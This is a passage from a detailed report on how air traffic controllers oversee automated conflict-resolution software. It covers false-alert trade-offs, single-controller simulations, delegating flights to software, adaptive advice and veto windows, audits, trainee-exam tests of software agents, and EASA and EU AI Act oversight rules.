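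On 13 November the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials blamed ageing equipment. Sources told CBS News for *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) that a network update had led to a system crash. The incident therefore provides little evidence about SMART's reliability. A nationwide ground stop, the most drastic limit on traffic, prevents new aircraft from reaching controllers but does not separate those already in the air.

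### Whether an earlier check is a better check

A traffic manager may have an hour to judge a recommendation, while a radar controller may have 90 seconds. This is a good reason to move decisions earlier, but the two are answering different questions. A flight that leaves ten minutes late will be about 80 nautical miles behind its forecast position. The traffic manager can still estimate how many aircraft will be in a sector, but can't tell which two will pass within 5 miles of each other.

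A careful review of a SMART recommendation therefore can't replace a later check for conflicts, but it can affect how much time the controller has for that check. If the traffic manager relies on a wrong forecast and too many flights arrive at once, the controller will have less time to check them an hour later. So the forecasts matter for safety, even though the tool's purpose is to reduce delays.

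Conflict probes predict conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, and predicting further ahead gives more time to act but less certainty. Suppose the predicted distance at which two level aircraft will pass may be wrong by up to 0.2 nautical miles for each minute ahead, roughly the effect of a 12-knot speed error. To catch every conflict, the probe has to flag all pairs predicted to pass within 5 nautical miles plus the possible error. If passing distances are evenly spread, the number of flagged pairs rises in proportion to that combined distance.

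| Look-ahead time | Possible error | Pairs flagged per 10 real conflicts | Share of false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.4 miles | 10.8 | 7% |
| 5 minutes | 1 mile | 12 | 17% |
| 10 minutes | 2 miles | 14 | 29% |
| 20 minutes | 4 miles | 18 | 44% |

At 17.7 seconds each, 18 reviews take 5.3 minutes and 12 take 3.5. In this example, 15 more minutes of warning adds less than two minutes to the controller's checking time per ten conflicts. The earlier warning is worth the added checking if the controller can do the checks in quiet moments.

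The error rate is an assumption, however, and the table leaves out other causes of false alerts. In the radar study of live short-term alerts, 47% were false, compared with the 7% calculated for a two-minute look-ahead. One likely reason is that software often has no information about what the controller has already arranged. With a longer look-ahead, controllers may give more instructions before the predicted conflict, so real probes could lose accuracy faster than the table suggests.

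Climbing aircraft make this trade-off much worse. If the software's estimate of the climb rate can be wrong by up to 500 feet per minute, the predicted height could be wrong by the full 1,000-foot separation minimum after two minutes. By the same method, half of the alerts would be false at two minutes and 71% at five. The error stops growing once the aircraft reaches its cleared level, so these figures are too high for short climbs. Even so, one look-ahead time for all traffic is probably a poor choice. A provider could show conflicts between level aircraft 15 or 20 minutes ahead and wait longer before showing those that depend on a climb.

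Controllers can also postpone an uncertain case until the prediction improves. This avoids turning an aircraft unnecessarily, but they then have to remember to check the same pair of aircraft again. If they postpone most early alerts, the longer look-ahead gives them more work and hardly any earlier decisions.

### Using the gain for more traffic

Controllers may not keep any time these methods save. The FAA said SMART should increase capacity as well as ease pressure on controllers, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. European planners have a similar aim. Zenner's *The need for ATFM Capacity Determination* quotes guidance that capacity should meet demand in typical busy hours, and gives delay targets that fall from 0.9 minutes per flight in 2025 to 0.5 in 2028.

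A workload threshold can automatically turn saved time into extra traffic. If a new tool cuts the controller's task time per flight by a fifth, the 42 minutes are enough for 25% more flights, and the calculated capacity rises by the same amount. If planners use all of that capacity, the controller is as busy as before. Conflicts would increase by about 56% if they rise with the square of the traffic, so a good simulation would include the extra work and show a capacity increase somewhat below 25%.

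Higher traffic also leaves the controller worse off if the tool fails. Without the tool, that traffic would require at least 52.5 minutes of work per hour, an occupancy of 87.5%. At that level, the simple queueing formula gives an average time in system of eight times the length of a task, compared with 3.3 times at 70%. Because a higher traffic limit may be unworkable without the tool, planners who adopt one need a way to reduce traffic quickly.

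Using the gain to handle more traffic is legitimate, since passengers benefit from shorter delays and airlines from lower costs. But traffic won't necessarily grow. Runways limit how many flights many airports can take, and SMART could shorten queues by spreading the same number of flights more evenly. According to WVIA, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate hearing that the agency should manage traffic rather than let airlines "simply schedule however they want". If the FAA uses its forecasts to reduce peaks in traffic and leaves the sector limits unchanged, controllers could keep some of the time saved.

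The American rules allow managers to raise a sector's limit temporarily when conditions let it handle more traffic. Both the traffic management unit and representatives of the controllers' own area must agree to a change in the baseline limit. Those representatives could refuse an increase until the workload model includes the time needed to check the tool's advice.

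## Dividing the work among controllers and automation

A controller gains time when another person or software takes over part of the job, even if traffic and sector limits stay the same. Air traffic organisations have long added a second person for this purpose. Researchers have also tried having software handle some flights entirely, or step in only when the controller's decisions start to make the traffic harder to manage. All of these arrangements create some new work, because the controller has to keep track of who is responsible for what.

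### What the second controller checks

The planning controller looks at the same aircraft as the radar controller, but earlier and for a different purpose. He has a good chance of noticing an aircraft that is about to leave the sector at the wrong level, because exit levels are his job. He could also judge an automated advisory while his colleague is on the radio, although the team would need a rule about whose approval counts.

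When managers combine the radar and planning positions, one controller has to handle both conflicts and coordination with other sectors. Suppose a radar controller is busy 60% of the time, and the planning controller's tasks would take up another 20%. By the simple queueing formula, the average time to complete a task, including waiting, doubles from 2.5 to 5 times the task's length. The real increase would be smaller, because a lone controller doesn't have to talk to a partner. But he also has nobody to notice his mistakes, as at Überlingen. Controller positions were also combined at the time of the Reagan National accident.

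Some organisations already plan for one controller per sector, usually with restrictions. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues explain in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (2025) that US en-route sectors have one to three controllers depending on traffic, and that one person typically works alone when traffic is light and steady. In Lithuania, airport towers and approach units schedule lone controllers either in light traffic or after an expert has confirmed that the controller can cope. Those controllers concentrate on safety and give up some efficiency.

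### One controller with six tools

In autumn 2023, Hunger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested whether software could let one controller handle the traffic of a two-person team. Seven controllers from Germany and Austria worked in a simulated Maastricht sector over north-west Germany. They worked alone and in a two-person team, with traffic at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity in each case. The researchers analysed 47 minutes of each one-hour run.

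The lone controller had six additional tools. One highlighted aircraft that would come into conflict within five minutes. Another automatically accepted requests from neighbouring sectors if they caused no conflict, which removed some decisions. A third calculated new routes on request. The others showed exit conditions and forecast traffic density, or used sounds to signal events such as an aircraft entering the sector. The lone controller could also send common instructions to every aircraft by data link, while the teams used the radio.

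| | Team, 40% | Alone, 40% | Team, 80% | Alone, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Losses of separation, all runs | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Time spent transmitting by radio | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| Exit-level errors per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |

The exit-level averages at 40% come from fewer runs because a fault disabled electronic coordination in some runs. None of the differences in separation or exit levels was statistically significant.

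Hunger and colleagues conclude that a single controller can handle up to 80% of declared capacity without harm to safety or efficiency, provided that most aircraft have data link and the controller has suitable tools. No loss of separation occurred in 14 runs, which is encouraging. But the lone controllers also had new tools and a nearly silent radio, so the simulation can't show what a second person contributes. A team with the same tools and data link might have done even better, and the researchers say that wider use of data link would also help two-person teams.

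The teams were at a further disadvantage because the simulated planning controller could use only a limited electronic tool to coordinate with other sectors. The simulated pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected to make differences between the conditions easier to see. Six losses of separation in seven runs would be an alarming rate for real teams, so the figures are useful only for comparing the conditions.

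At 40%, lone controllers made more exit-level errors even though they rated the traffic as relaxed. Their highlighting tool did not mark aircraft that still had to reach their exit level, and Hunger and colleagues suggest that a planning controller would have caught some of these errors. If they are right, software can replace a second person's checks only where its designers thought to include them.

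The workload results were mixed. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 5 when prompted every three minutes. They took 8.3 seconds to answer in the team runs and 6.6 seconds when alone, possibly because working alone was easier or because team members were talking to each other when the prompt appeared. The ratings did not differ significantly, but in a separate analysis of questionnaires, the controllers reported somewhat more workload when alone.

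The result also depends on pilots answering quickly. In the simulation, pilots replied to data-link messages about as fast as to radio calls. Hunger and colleagues give two minutes as the usual data-link response time today, which is as long as the full warning time from a short-term conflict alert. A lone controller with an urgent conflict would have to go back to the radio.

The researchers estimate that single-controller operation could raise cost efficiency by 40%, but describe the calculation as purely theoretical. It leaves out the cost of the new tools and compares the single controller with half of a team, although both members of a team deal with every aircraft. Earlier work they cite assumed that adding a second controller raises capacity by 60%. On that assumption, one person without new tools could already handle 62.5% of a pair's traffic, so raising that share to 80% would be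 an increase of about 28%.

### Giving whole flights to software

A lone controller with better tools still has to think about every aircraft. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to divide the flights between controller and software, developed by Delft University of Technology and EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht. Under this approach, software takes complete charge of some flights, including detecting their conflicts and sending their instructions, while the controller directs the other flights in the same sector.

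The software would start with "basic" flights, which need little monitoring or thought. One example is an aircraft that crosses the sector in level flight, far from other traffic. But delegating only flights like that saves little time, because controllers already give them little attention. De Rooij and colleagues therefore want the software to also take some flights that need instructions, such as those making a routine descent to an agreed exit level.

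This arrangement keeps controllers' skills in use, because they still solve conflicts from start to finish. De Rooij and colleagues contrast it with giving software one task for all flights. They cite research in which controllers whose software detected conflicts became less aware of the traffic and chose less efficient solutions.

But delegating half the flights removes much less than half of the checking. If the software directs eight of sixteen aircraft, only 28 of the 120 pairs are between delegated flights, and the other 92 include at least one flight that the controller directs. If it directs four, 114 of the 120 pairs include one of the controller's flights. The actual reduction should be larger, since a good selection would delegate flights that are unlikely to come near others, or the software could take over some of the conflicts between its flights and the controller's.

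The controller may also stop noticing the delegated flights. In an earlier simulation by the Delft group, six controllers could hand individual flights to software and take them back. They accepted the arrangement but seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over. Delegation saves time because controllers attend less to those flights, but this becomes a problem if one of them conflicts with a flight the controller is still handling.

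Removing radio calls could make this worse. Controllers at Maastricht find and solve most conflicts when an aircraft first calls in, according to research cited by de Rooij and colleagues. Their concept assumes that the controller and the software communicate only by data link, so a delegated flight would enter the sector without a call, and the controller would lose a prompt to compare it with the rest of the traffic.

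### Who acts in a mixed conflict

Suppose the software is directing an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet, and the controller has cleared another aircraft to climb through that level to 37,000 feet. The two are on course to pass too close to each other. Maastricht's near-term conflict alert appears six minutes before the predicted loss of separation. De Rooij and colleagues list several ways to decide who solves the conflict.

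The controller could be responsible for resolving a conflict between a climbing aircraft he directs and another that the software directs. He can stop the climb at 34,000 feet, or hand the climbing aircraft to the software so that the software directs both. This avoids two sets of instructions, but it brings back work that delegation was supposed to remove. The controller also has to learn about a flight he may have ignored since it entered the sector.

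The software could instead propose a solution. De Rooij and colleagues would let it turn the aircraft it controls unless the human controller objects within a set time. It would need the controller's approval to stop the other aircraft's climb, because he is responsible for that aircraft. If he is too busy to answer, the software could therefore still make the turn but could not stop the climb.

The software could instead steer the aircraft it controls around the climbing one. This takes none of the controller's time, but the turn may be longer than necessary, since a short stop in the climb might have been enough. The turn may also clash with a solution the controller has chosen but not yet sent, as happened in some of the losses of separation in NASA's three-hour runs.

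A deadline would avoid the worst outcome, in which the controller and the software each leave the conflict to the other. For example, the software could turn the cruising aircraft four minutes before the predicted loss of separation unless the controller had stopped the climb or claimed the conflict. The controller would have two minutes to act before the software did. At 80% occupancy, the controller would often miss that deadline, since a 28.6-second task then takes an average of 143 seconds to complete by the simple formula. The software would still turn the aircraft, leaving time to stop the climb if the turn failed.

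De Rooij and colleagues make the controller ultimately responsible for every flight in the sector, including those delegated to automation. That is hard to defend if the design encourages controllers to ignore the delegated flights, because they would be responsible for decisions they had no reason to look at and perhaps no time to change.

### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL is trying to build this kind of system in its ARGOS project. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes two routes to full automation. In the first, software gradually takes over more functions for all traffic, and controllers go through a stage of mainly monitoring its decisions. In the second, software takes over simple situations completely, then harder ones. Maastricht chose the second route to avoid the monitoring stage.

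ARGOS is meant to keep aircraft apart without help in simple traffic, and to support the controller's decisions and help carry them out when traffic is complex. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says the system will propose the best conflict-free solutions to the controller and could carry them out itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

The software's separation requirement grows with the look-ahead time. According to Hendrickx, aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. An 8-mile requirement would flag about 16 pairs for every ten real conflicts, by the method used above for conflict probes. Reviewing all 16 at the 1992 pace would take controllers 4.7 minutes. If ARGOS solved them alone, the extra margin would not add to the controller's work, but some aircraft would turn unnecessarily.

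ARGOS also has to sort flights into basic and non-basic, and a flight can change category. A storm might force four of eight delegated flights to leave their routes within a few minutes. If the software returned them, the controller would have 12 flights instead of eight, and the number of possible pairs among his flights would rise from 28 to 66. He would also be getting unfamiliar flights just when his own needed new routes, and an average figure for workload saved would not show this surge.

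Hendrickx's presentation also lists a shift in liability from operators to organisations and producers, and from negligence to defective products. This shift fits full automation better than a rule that leaves the controller responsible for everything. But it can conflict with full automation as long as the controller can take any flight back, because a court might ask why he didn't.

ARGOS was still under development in 2026. In May, EUROCONTROL (2026) was seeking a programmer for the ARGOS user interface. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records another programming contract, signed on 23 July and worth 509,520 euros. Neither notice shows how well the prototype performs.

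The known trial activity for ARGOS concerns preventing contrails, the ice clouds that aircraft leave behind. Slides from EUROCONTROL (2023) list it for this purpose in "shadow" mode, in which software runs alongside the live system without directing aircraft. EUROCONTROL (2024) lists a Maastricht trial of automated support for clearances that avoid contrails, which may or may not have used ARGOS. There appear to be no published results on whether ARGOS can keep aircraft apart, or on how controllers respond when it returns a flight to them.

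### Advice triggered by the controller's own decisions

A controller in a hurry may solve one conflict with a turn that causes another. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) cite a study in which half of the solutions that followed a short-term conflict alert led to further alerts. They tested software at Delft that stays in the background until it detects such decisions, then briefly offers advice.

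The software extends each aircraft's current track in a straight line and counts the pairs that will come within 5 miles of each other in the next five minutes. When the participant turns an aircraft, the software counts again. It also calculates four alternatives, turning either of the two aircraft left or right. If the participant's turn adds more conflicts than the best alternative would, the software records the decision as "self-complicating".

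After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the run, the software recommended turns for 30 seconds. If the participant did not accept or reject a recommendation within 15 seconds, the software carried it out. This veto window is short, since at least half of the reviews timed in 1992 took longer than 15 seconds. However, the Delft display drew the proposed turn on the radar screen, which should make it quicker to judge.

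Eighteen students and staff members took part, none of them professional controllers. The researchers left out two who performed much worse than the others. Each run had nine planned conflicts in 15 minutes, with about 11 aircraft in the sector at a time. The simulator ran at double speed. Participants could turn aircraft but not change their altitude.

The most sensitive setting, which offered advice after a single bad decision, was active 24% of the time. It led to significantly fewer short-term conflict alerts than the other settings or no support. Participants also created fewer new conflicts and gave fewer turns than without support. They accepted about 85% of the advice.

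Participants did not report significantly less workload. Mental demand fell slightly with the more sensitive settings, while effort and frustration rose. Participants turned aircraft less often but also had to answer the advice, so their total number of actions stayed about the same. The software improved the traffic without giving the controller noticeably more time.

Many participants complained that the advice interfered with their plans. They would knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The software had no information about the later turn, so it recorded a mistake and offered a different solution. The participant then had 15 seconds to judge the advice and reconsider his own plan.

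It is harder to say whether participants were right to reject the advice. Those using the most sensitive setting created an average of eight extra conflicts, compared with three when the software worked alone. IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of this difference to rejected advice. But the support started only after a participant had created a conflict. It was active for 24% of a 15-minute run, which corresponds to about seven activations of 30 seconds each. The decisions that triggered these activations could account for most of the eight conflicts, even if participants had accepted all the advice that followed.

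The only loss of separation in the experiment came after a participant rejected an advisory. One case is too few to show that rejecting advice is dangerous, but it illustrates why a designer can't treat rejections as harmless differences in style.

IJtsma and colleagues conclude that software should not intervene in decisions like this unless it can better infer what the controller intends. They expect professionals to have more elaborate plans than students, which could make the problem worse. Professionals might also trigger the support less often, because they make fewer poor decisions. The researchers suggest instead letting controllers choose their own level of support, or having the software show only which pairs of aircraft will conflict. The second option would remove the 15-second deadline, but the controller would still have to find a solution.

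### Taking a conflict back from software

NASA tested a less intrusive arrangement in an August 2012 simulation that Cabrall and colleagues describe. Software solved most conflicts without approval, as in the centre's earlier work with doubled traffic, but controllers could now stop it from sending solutions to particular aircraft. To do this, they entered "NU", for "no uplinks", and selected the aircraft. Entering "AU" allowed the software to act again.

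The researchers also gave controllers more time to step in. A conflict could appear on the display ten minutes before the predicted loss of separation, and the software could not send a solution until eight minutes before, so controllers had up to two minutes to claim the conflict. When the software detected a conflict late, they still had at most one minute, as in 2010.

Five FAA managers with current radar qualifications each worked one high-altitude sector near Cleveland in six runs of 40 minutes. The software and the controllers sent 709 changes of route, level or speed, including 288 that the software sent by itself. Controllers sent 248 before the software had started to work on a conflict or when it had detected none. Aircraft lost separation only twice, coming slightly under 5 miles apart each time, and the researchers traced these losses to a simulated pilot's error and a badly designed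 scenario.

Controllers blocked the software 100 times, counting each aircraft separately. The blocks that they later lifted themselves lasted between 20 and 379 seconds, with an average of 115. These times include everything that happened between blocking the software and lifting the block, so the average is not the time a handover takes. A controller may have solved the conflict in 20 seconds and left the block in place while watching the aircraft turn.

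The design's main strength is that the command takes very little time. A busy controller can claim a conflict first and work out the solution afterwards. With an ordinary veto, he has to reject a specific proposal, which he may want to understand first.

A controller who claims a conflict also loses the software's protection against forgetting it. The block on the software remained until the controller lifted it or handed the aircraft to the next sector. If a pilot then reported an emergency, the controller might leave the original conflict unsolved, and the software could not send even its emergency turn on its own. A block that expired after a minute or two, with a warning beforehand, would reduce this risk, but Cabrall and colleagues did not test one.

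The controllers used the arrangement very differently. One, in a narrow sector, often blocked the software because he didn't trust its emergency turns. He wrote that he "did not allow the computer to get to the point of needing" one. Another, in the sector with the longest crossing times, left most conflicts to the software and never rated his workload above 2 out of 6. Each controller stayed in one sector throughout, so the researchers could not separate the effects of personality from those of airspace.

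Several controllers objected that the emergency function could only turn aircraft. They would often have preferred to stop a climb, so they stepped in before the software acted. Better solutions from the software could therefore reduce the number of handovers, which would save more time than making each handover faster.

The controllers in this study usually took over by choice, after they had seen the conflict and often with a plan. Taking over would take longer when the software cannot handle a flight and returns it to a controller who has not been following it. Shift changes at Maastricht give a rough idea of the time needed. De Rooij and colleagues say that a new controller, briefed by a colleague on the difficult flights, forms an initial picture of the sector in no more than one or two minutes. Software would have to provide that briefing, and the controller would have to take it in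 while already working.

Some proposals would move tasks between controllers and automation as conditions change. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues argue for flexible roles, with control shifting rapidly in emergencies when human judgement matters most. They also recognise that a person who takes over needs to rebuild awareness of the situation. An emergency leaves the least time for that, so a fixed division of work may be safer then, although it may be slower on an ordinary day.

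### Comparing the designs

The table's entries on failure are inferences from how the designs work. The German, NASA and adaptive-support experiments did not switch off the automation at peak load, and Hunger and colleagues list the failure of support tools as an open problem.

| Design | Decisions removed from the radar controller | New coordination work | If the automation fails at peak load | Strength of evidence |
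|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person team | Most entry and exit agreements | Agreeing who acts | Two people can share the extra work | Long routine use, but little here isolates the second person's checks |
| One controller with tools | None compared with a team; some coordination becomes automatic | Following the tools' alerts and data-link messages | One person has both jobs and must use the radio again | One simulation with seven controllers, up to 80% of declared capacity |
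| Allocation by flight | Routine decisions about delegated flights | Sorting flights and settling mixed conflicts | Many unfamiliar flights return together | A concept study and a trial with six controllers |
| Adaptive support | Few; the software offers solutions for short periods | Comparing advice with one's own plan | Support disappears when the controller is already struggling | One simulation, with no professional controllers |
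| Software acts unless blocked | Many conflict solutions | Blocking and unblocking aircraft | Unsolved conflicts return with minutes or less to go | One simulation with five controllers in heavy traffic |

Assigning whole flights to the software could save the most attention, because a controller can ignore a delegated flight as long as it stays clear of other traffic. It would probably also make a software failure hardest to recover from, because the controller would have to take over flights they had been ignoring. Adding a second person saves less attention on an ordinary day but still helps during a failure. A sensible combination would be to delegate only as many flights as the people on duty could take back, which may be few in a busy sector.

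### The shortage of controllers

Staffing limits how often managers can choose the second person. AVweb's *EUROCONTROL MUAC Handles Record Summer Traffic* (2025) reports that the Maastricht centre handled 677,010 flights in summer 2025 and was recruiting more than 100 controllers. Across Europe, traffic grew by 3.3% that summer while en-route delays due to staffing fell by 21%, according to EUROCONTROL figures in Aviation News Online's *European air traffic grew 3.3% in summer 2025, with fewer delays* (2025). Total en-route delays fell by 31%, so staffing delays fell more slowly than the rest, and delays were still above target. The FAA, as mentioned, is thousands of certified controllers short.

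Staffing a second position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If each controller spends 25 hours a week at the radar display after breaks, training and leave, that requires nearly seven people. A hundred recruits would fill about 15 such positions once qualified.

If managers added the second person only for the busiest six hours of each day, each position would need 42 extra staff hours a week, or fewer than two extra people. The same hundred recruits could then cover about 60 positions. One person would still work alone in the quiet hours, when an emergency or a failed telephone line can create more work than managers would expect from the traffic forecast, so a colleague would also need to be close enough to call back.

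## Checking automation before and after live operation

If a controller has no time to check automated advice and no second controller to check it, managers can move some of the checking to a time when no aircraft are waiting. Instructors and engineers can test the software before it handles live traffic, and auditors can review its decisions afterwards. They can spend an hour on a case that a radar controller has to judge in seconds. But these checks can prevent a bad turn only if the same fault has shown up earlier.

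### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting individual outputs as they appear. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many outputs and then changing the software, the training or the way people work. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law. An appendix applies it to air traffic control.

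In the appendix, controllers and their supervisors oversee the automation in real time. They can accept, change or override a recommendation, ask a colleague, or switch off part of the software. Gaube and colleagues write that this oversight may fail because controllers have a heavy workload and because the division of responsibilities between controller and supervisor is unclear.

In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, safety engineers and software developers review logs of accepted and rejected recommendations every week or month, and replay incidents. If a path was predicted wrongly, the log should include the wind estimate and aircraft performance figures the software used, so that an expert can trace the error. Compliance staff can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system.

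Faults in earlier simulations suggest what each layer of checking could catch. In the FAA's 2013 simulation, the software recommended altitudes that broke the rule on odd and even thousands of feet. Controllers noticed, but lost perhaps 20 seconds when it happened. A reviewer reading the log would see controllers repeatedly rejecting the same kind of advice, and the developers could then correct the software.

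Live approval could not have caught the conflicts that the software missed in NASA's three-hour runs. A review afterwards found that 33 of the 42 losses of separation involved a climbing or descending aircraft. Compliance staff could have kept such software out of sectors with many climbs and descents until the developers had improved it. They could also have stopped Zurich's practice of leaving one controller alone at night, which the controller on duty during the Überlingen collision could not change from the radar display.

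Gaube and colleagues are too optimistic about real-time oversight. They write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, with exceptions such as unusable control systems. But controllers in the 1992 study had working radar and radio and still never mentioned a quarter of their alerts. Gaube and colleagues' appendix is an example of how to fill in a template and contains no measurements of what controllers manage to check.

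### How much an audit can find

Suppose software issues 20 advisories an hour in each of ten sectors, 16 hours a day. A week's log then contains 22,400 advisories. If 1% are bad, controllers will have received 224 bad ones before the first weekly review.

Even outside live traffic, checking the whole log would take about 110 hours at the 1992 pace of 17.7 seconds per advisory. Auditors would probably need longer per advisory, because they have not been watching the traffic. A random 5% sample would take about five and a half hours at the same pace and contain about 11 bad advisories, enough to reveal a problem. Auditors can also start with advisories that controllers rejected or that preceded an alert.

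A fault that affects one advisory in 100,000 would appear about once a month in these ten sectors. A 5% sample would usually miss it, and even a full audit would find only one case, too few to show a pattern. Live review is therefore hardest to replace for rare faults, which are also the faults controllers are worst at noticing.

### Software on the trainee course

The most detailed recent test of software that controls air traffic before its deployment uses the exercises that NATS gives its trainees. Carvell and colleagues adapted the first part of the training, a five-month course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the final exercises stayed hidden from them, as they do from trainees.

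Each software agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute final exercises. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report, and graded four competencies as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. Safety covered keeping aircraft apart, controlling covered the choice and timing of instructions, planning covered looking ahead, and coordination covered meeting the conditions agreed with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then read the reports and gave each competency a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

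The Hawk agent followed rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. The Falcon agent planned a path for each aircraft and kept adjusting the paths with an optimisation algorithm. Carvell and colleagues tested both in January 2025, then revised Hawk and tested it again in August.

| Agent and test | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
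| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. In January, Hawk let three aircraft leave the sector at the wrong level, one of them by enough to involve two sectors above. The developers changed it to give exit levels more priority and look for conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed level. This check outside live traffic worked well because the developers learned from the instructors' reports what to change. If the retest used the same three exercises, though, some of the improvement may be specific to them.

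Both agents fell short on safety because, although they kept aircraft apart, they did not always ensure separation. The instructors counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation for Hawk.

Grading the software's technique gives much more information than counting losses of separation. Ninety minutes without a loss is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to two losses an hour. Software that lost separation once every 2.3 hours, the average for a sector in NASA's three-hour runs, would have about an even chance of completing 90 minutes without one. To show with the same confidence that losses occur less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer would need 30,000 hours without a loss. Fast-time simulation could supply those hours, but an instructor could not watch them.

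### Whether instructors agree

A test that relies on human judgement is useful only if different judges reach similar verdicts. Carvell and colleagues therefore replayed 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by trainees and others by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each one independently.

The average correlation between instructors' rankings (Spearman's rho, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship) was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both were well above the values from randomly shuffled scores. Instructors agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees, so they seem able to apply their usual standards to software.

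Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. It is clearly better than chance, but with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors could still grade the same run differently. One instructor's mark would be a weak basis for approving software that will handle thousands of flights. The separate assessor helps, and a regulator could also require several instructors to grade each run.

### What a pass would leave untested

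Passing would have shown that Hawk could control this traffic to a trainee's standard, but not that a controller could supervise it. The instructors had no other aircraft to look after and no need to intervene, so they could spend the whole half hour watching Hawk's technique and taking notes. Supervising it would be harder, because a controller has to stop a bad clearance before it reaches the pilot.

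The same exercises could test how well a controller does that job. Researchers could put a controller in charge of Hawk, with normal radio traffic, and count how many of the seven faulty clearances he stopped. They could then repeat the test with less time for each decision. This would supply the mixture of good and bad advice that the experiments on acceptance lacked, and the bad advice would come from real software.

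The test also covers only part of the trainee course. It omits communication, human factors and negotiation with neighbouring sectors. It also omits the rule on odd and even levels, so an agent with the same fault as the FAA's and NASA's software could have passed. The first course is much simpler than live control, and human trainees still have several stages of training after it.

Any approval before live use also depends on the simulator. The researchers compared their simulated flight paths with those from the training college's simulator. Average errors in the three exercises were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less sideways and under 40 feet vertically. These errors were small enough to preserve the conflicts the instructors designed. But the comparison is between two simulators, so it provides little evidence about pilot behavior and weather that neither simulator reproduces.

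### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels. The air traffic control examples in the last column do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
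|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Software that cleans up stored traffic data |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | An advisory that needs the controller's approval |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A turn that goes out unless the controller vetoes it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Software that separates some flights by itself |

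The levels describe who has authority, but not how much time is available. An advisory that needs approval would be at Level 1 whether it appears eight minutes or 60 seconds before a loss of separation. With only 60 seconds, a busy controller may approve it unread, in effect leaving the decision to the software. An approval process based only on the level would treat the two cases alike.

EASA recognises the problem in general terms, writing that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A regulator could use that question to demand a time budget for the busiest traffic in which the tool will run.

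Under EASA's approach to tools that aviation organisations use, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on it without that check. If the same principle applied to live advice, a manufacturer could count the controller's approval as a safeguard only after showing that controllers have time to verify the advice. Otherwise, the software would need the stronger evidence required for unverified output.

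EASA's AI rules are still at the proposal stage. The agency published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it aims to prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will apply these general standards to particular parts of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not responded to them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

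EASA's guidance is ahead of its rules and is moving towards less live supervision. In March 2024, EASA (2024) published the second issue of its concept paper, which covers systems that automatically take decisions under human oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue that extends to Level 3, where the human may be at a distance or absent during operation. Real-time review can't be the main safeguard for such a system, so most of the evidence would have to come from tests beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

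The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing ways to assure the safety of AI, mainly in aircraft. It does not set a minimum time for controllers to review automated decisions.

### How far Article 14 reaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article doesn't specify how much time they must have for any of this.

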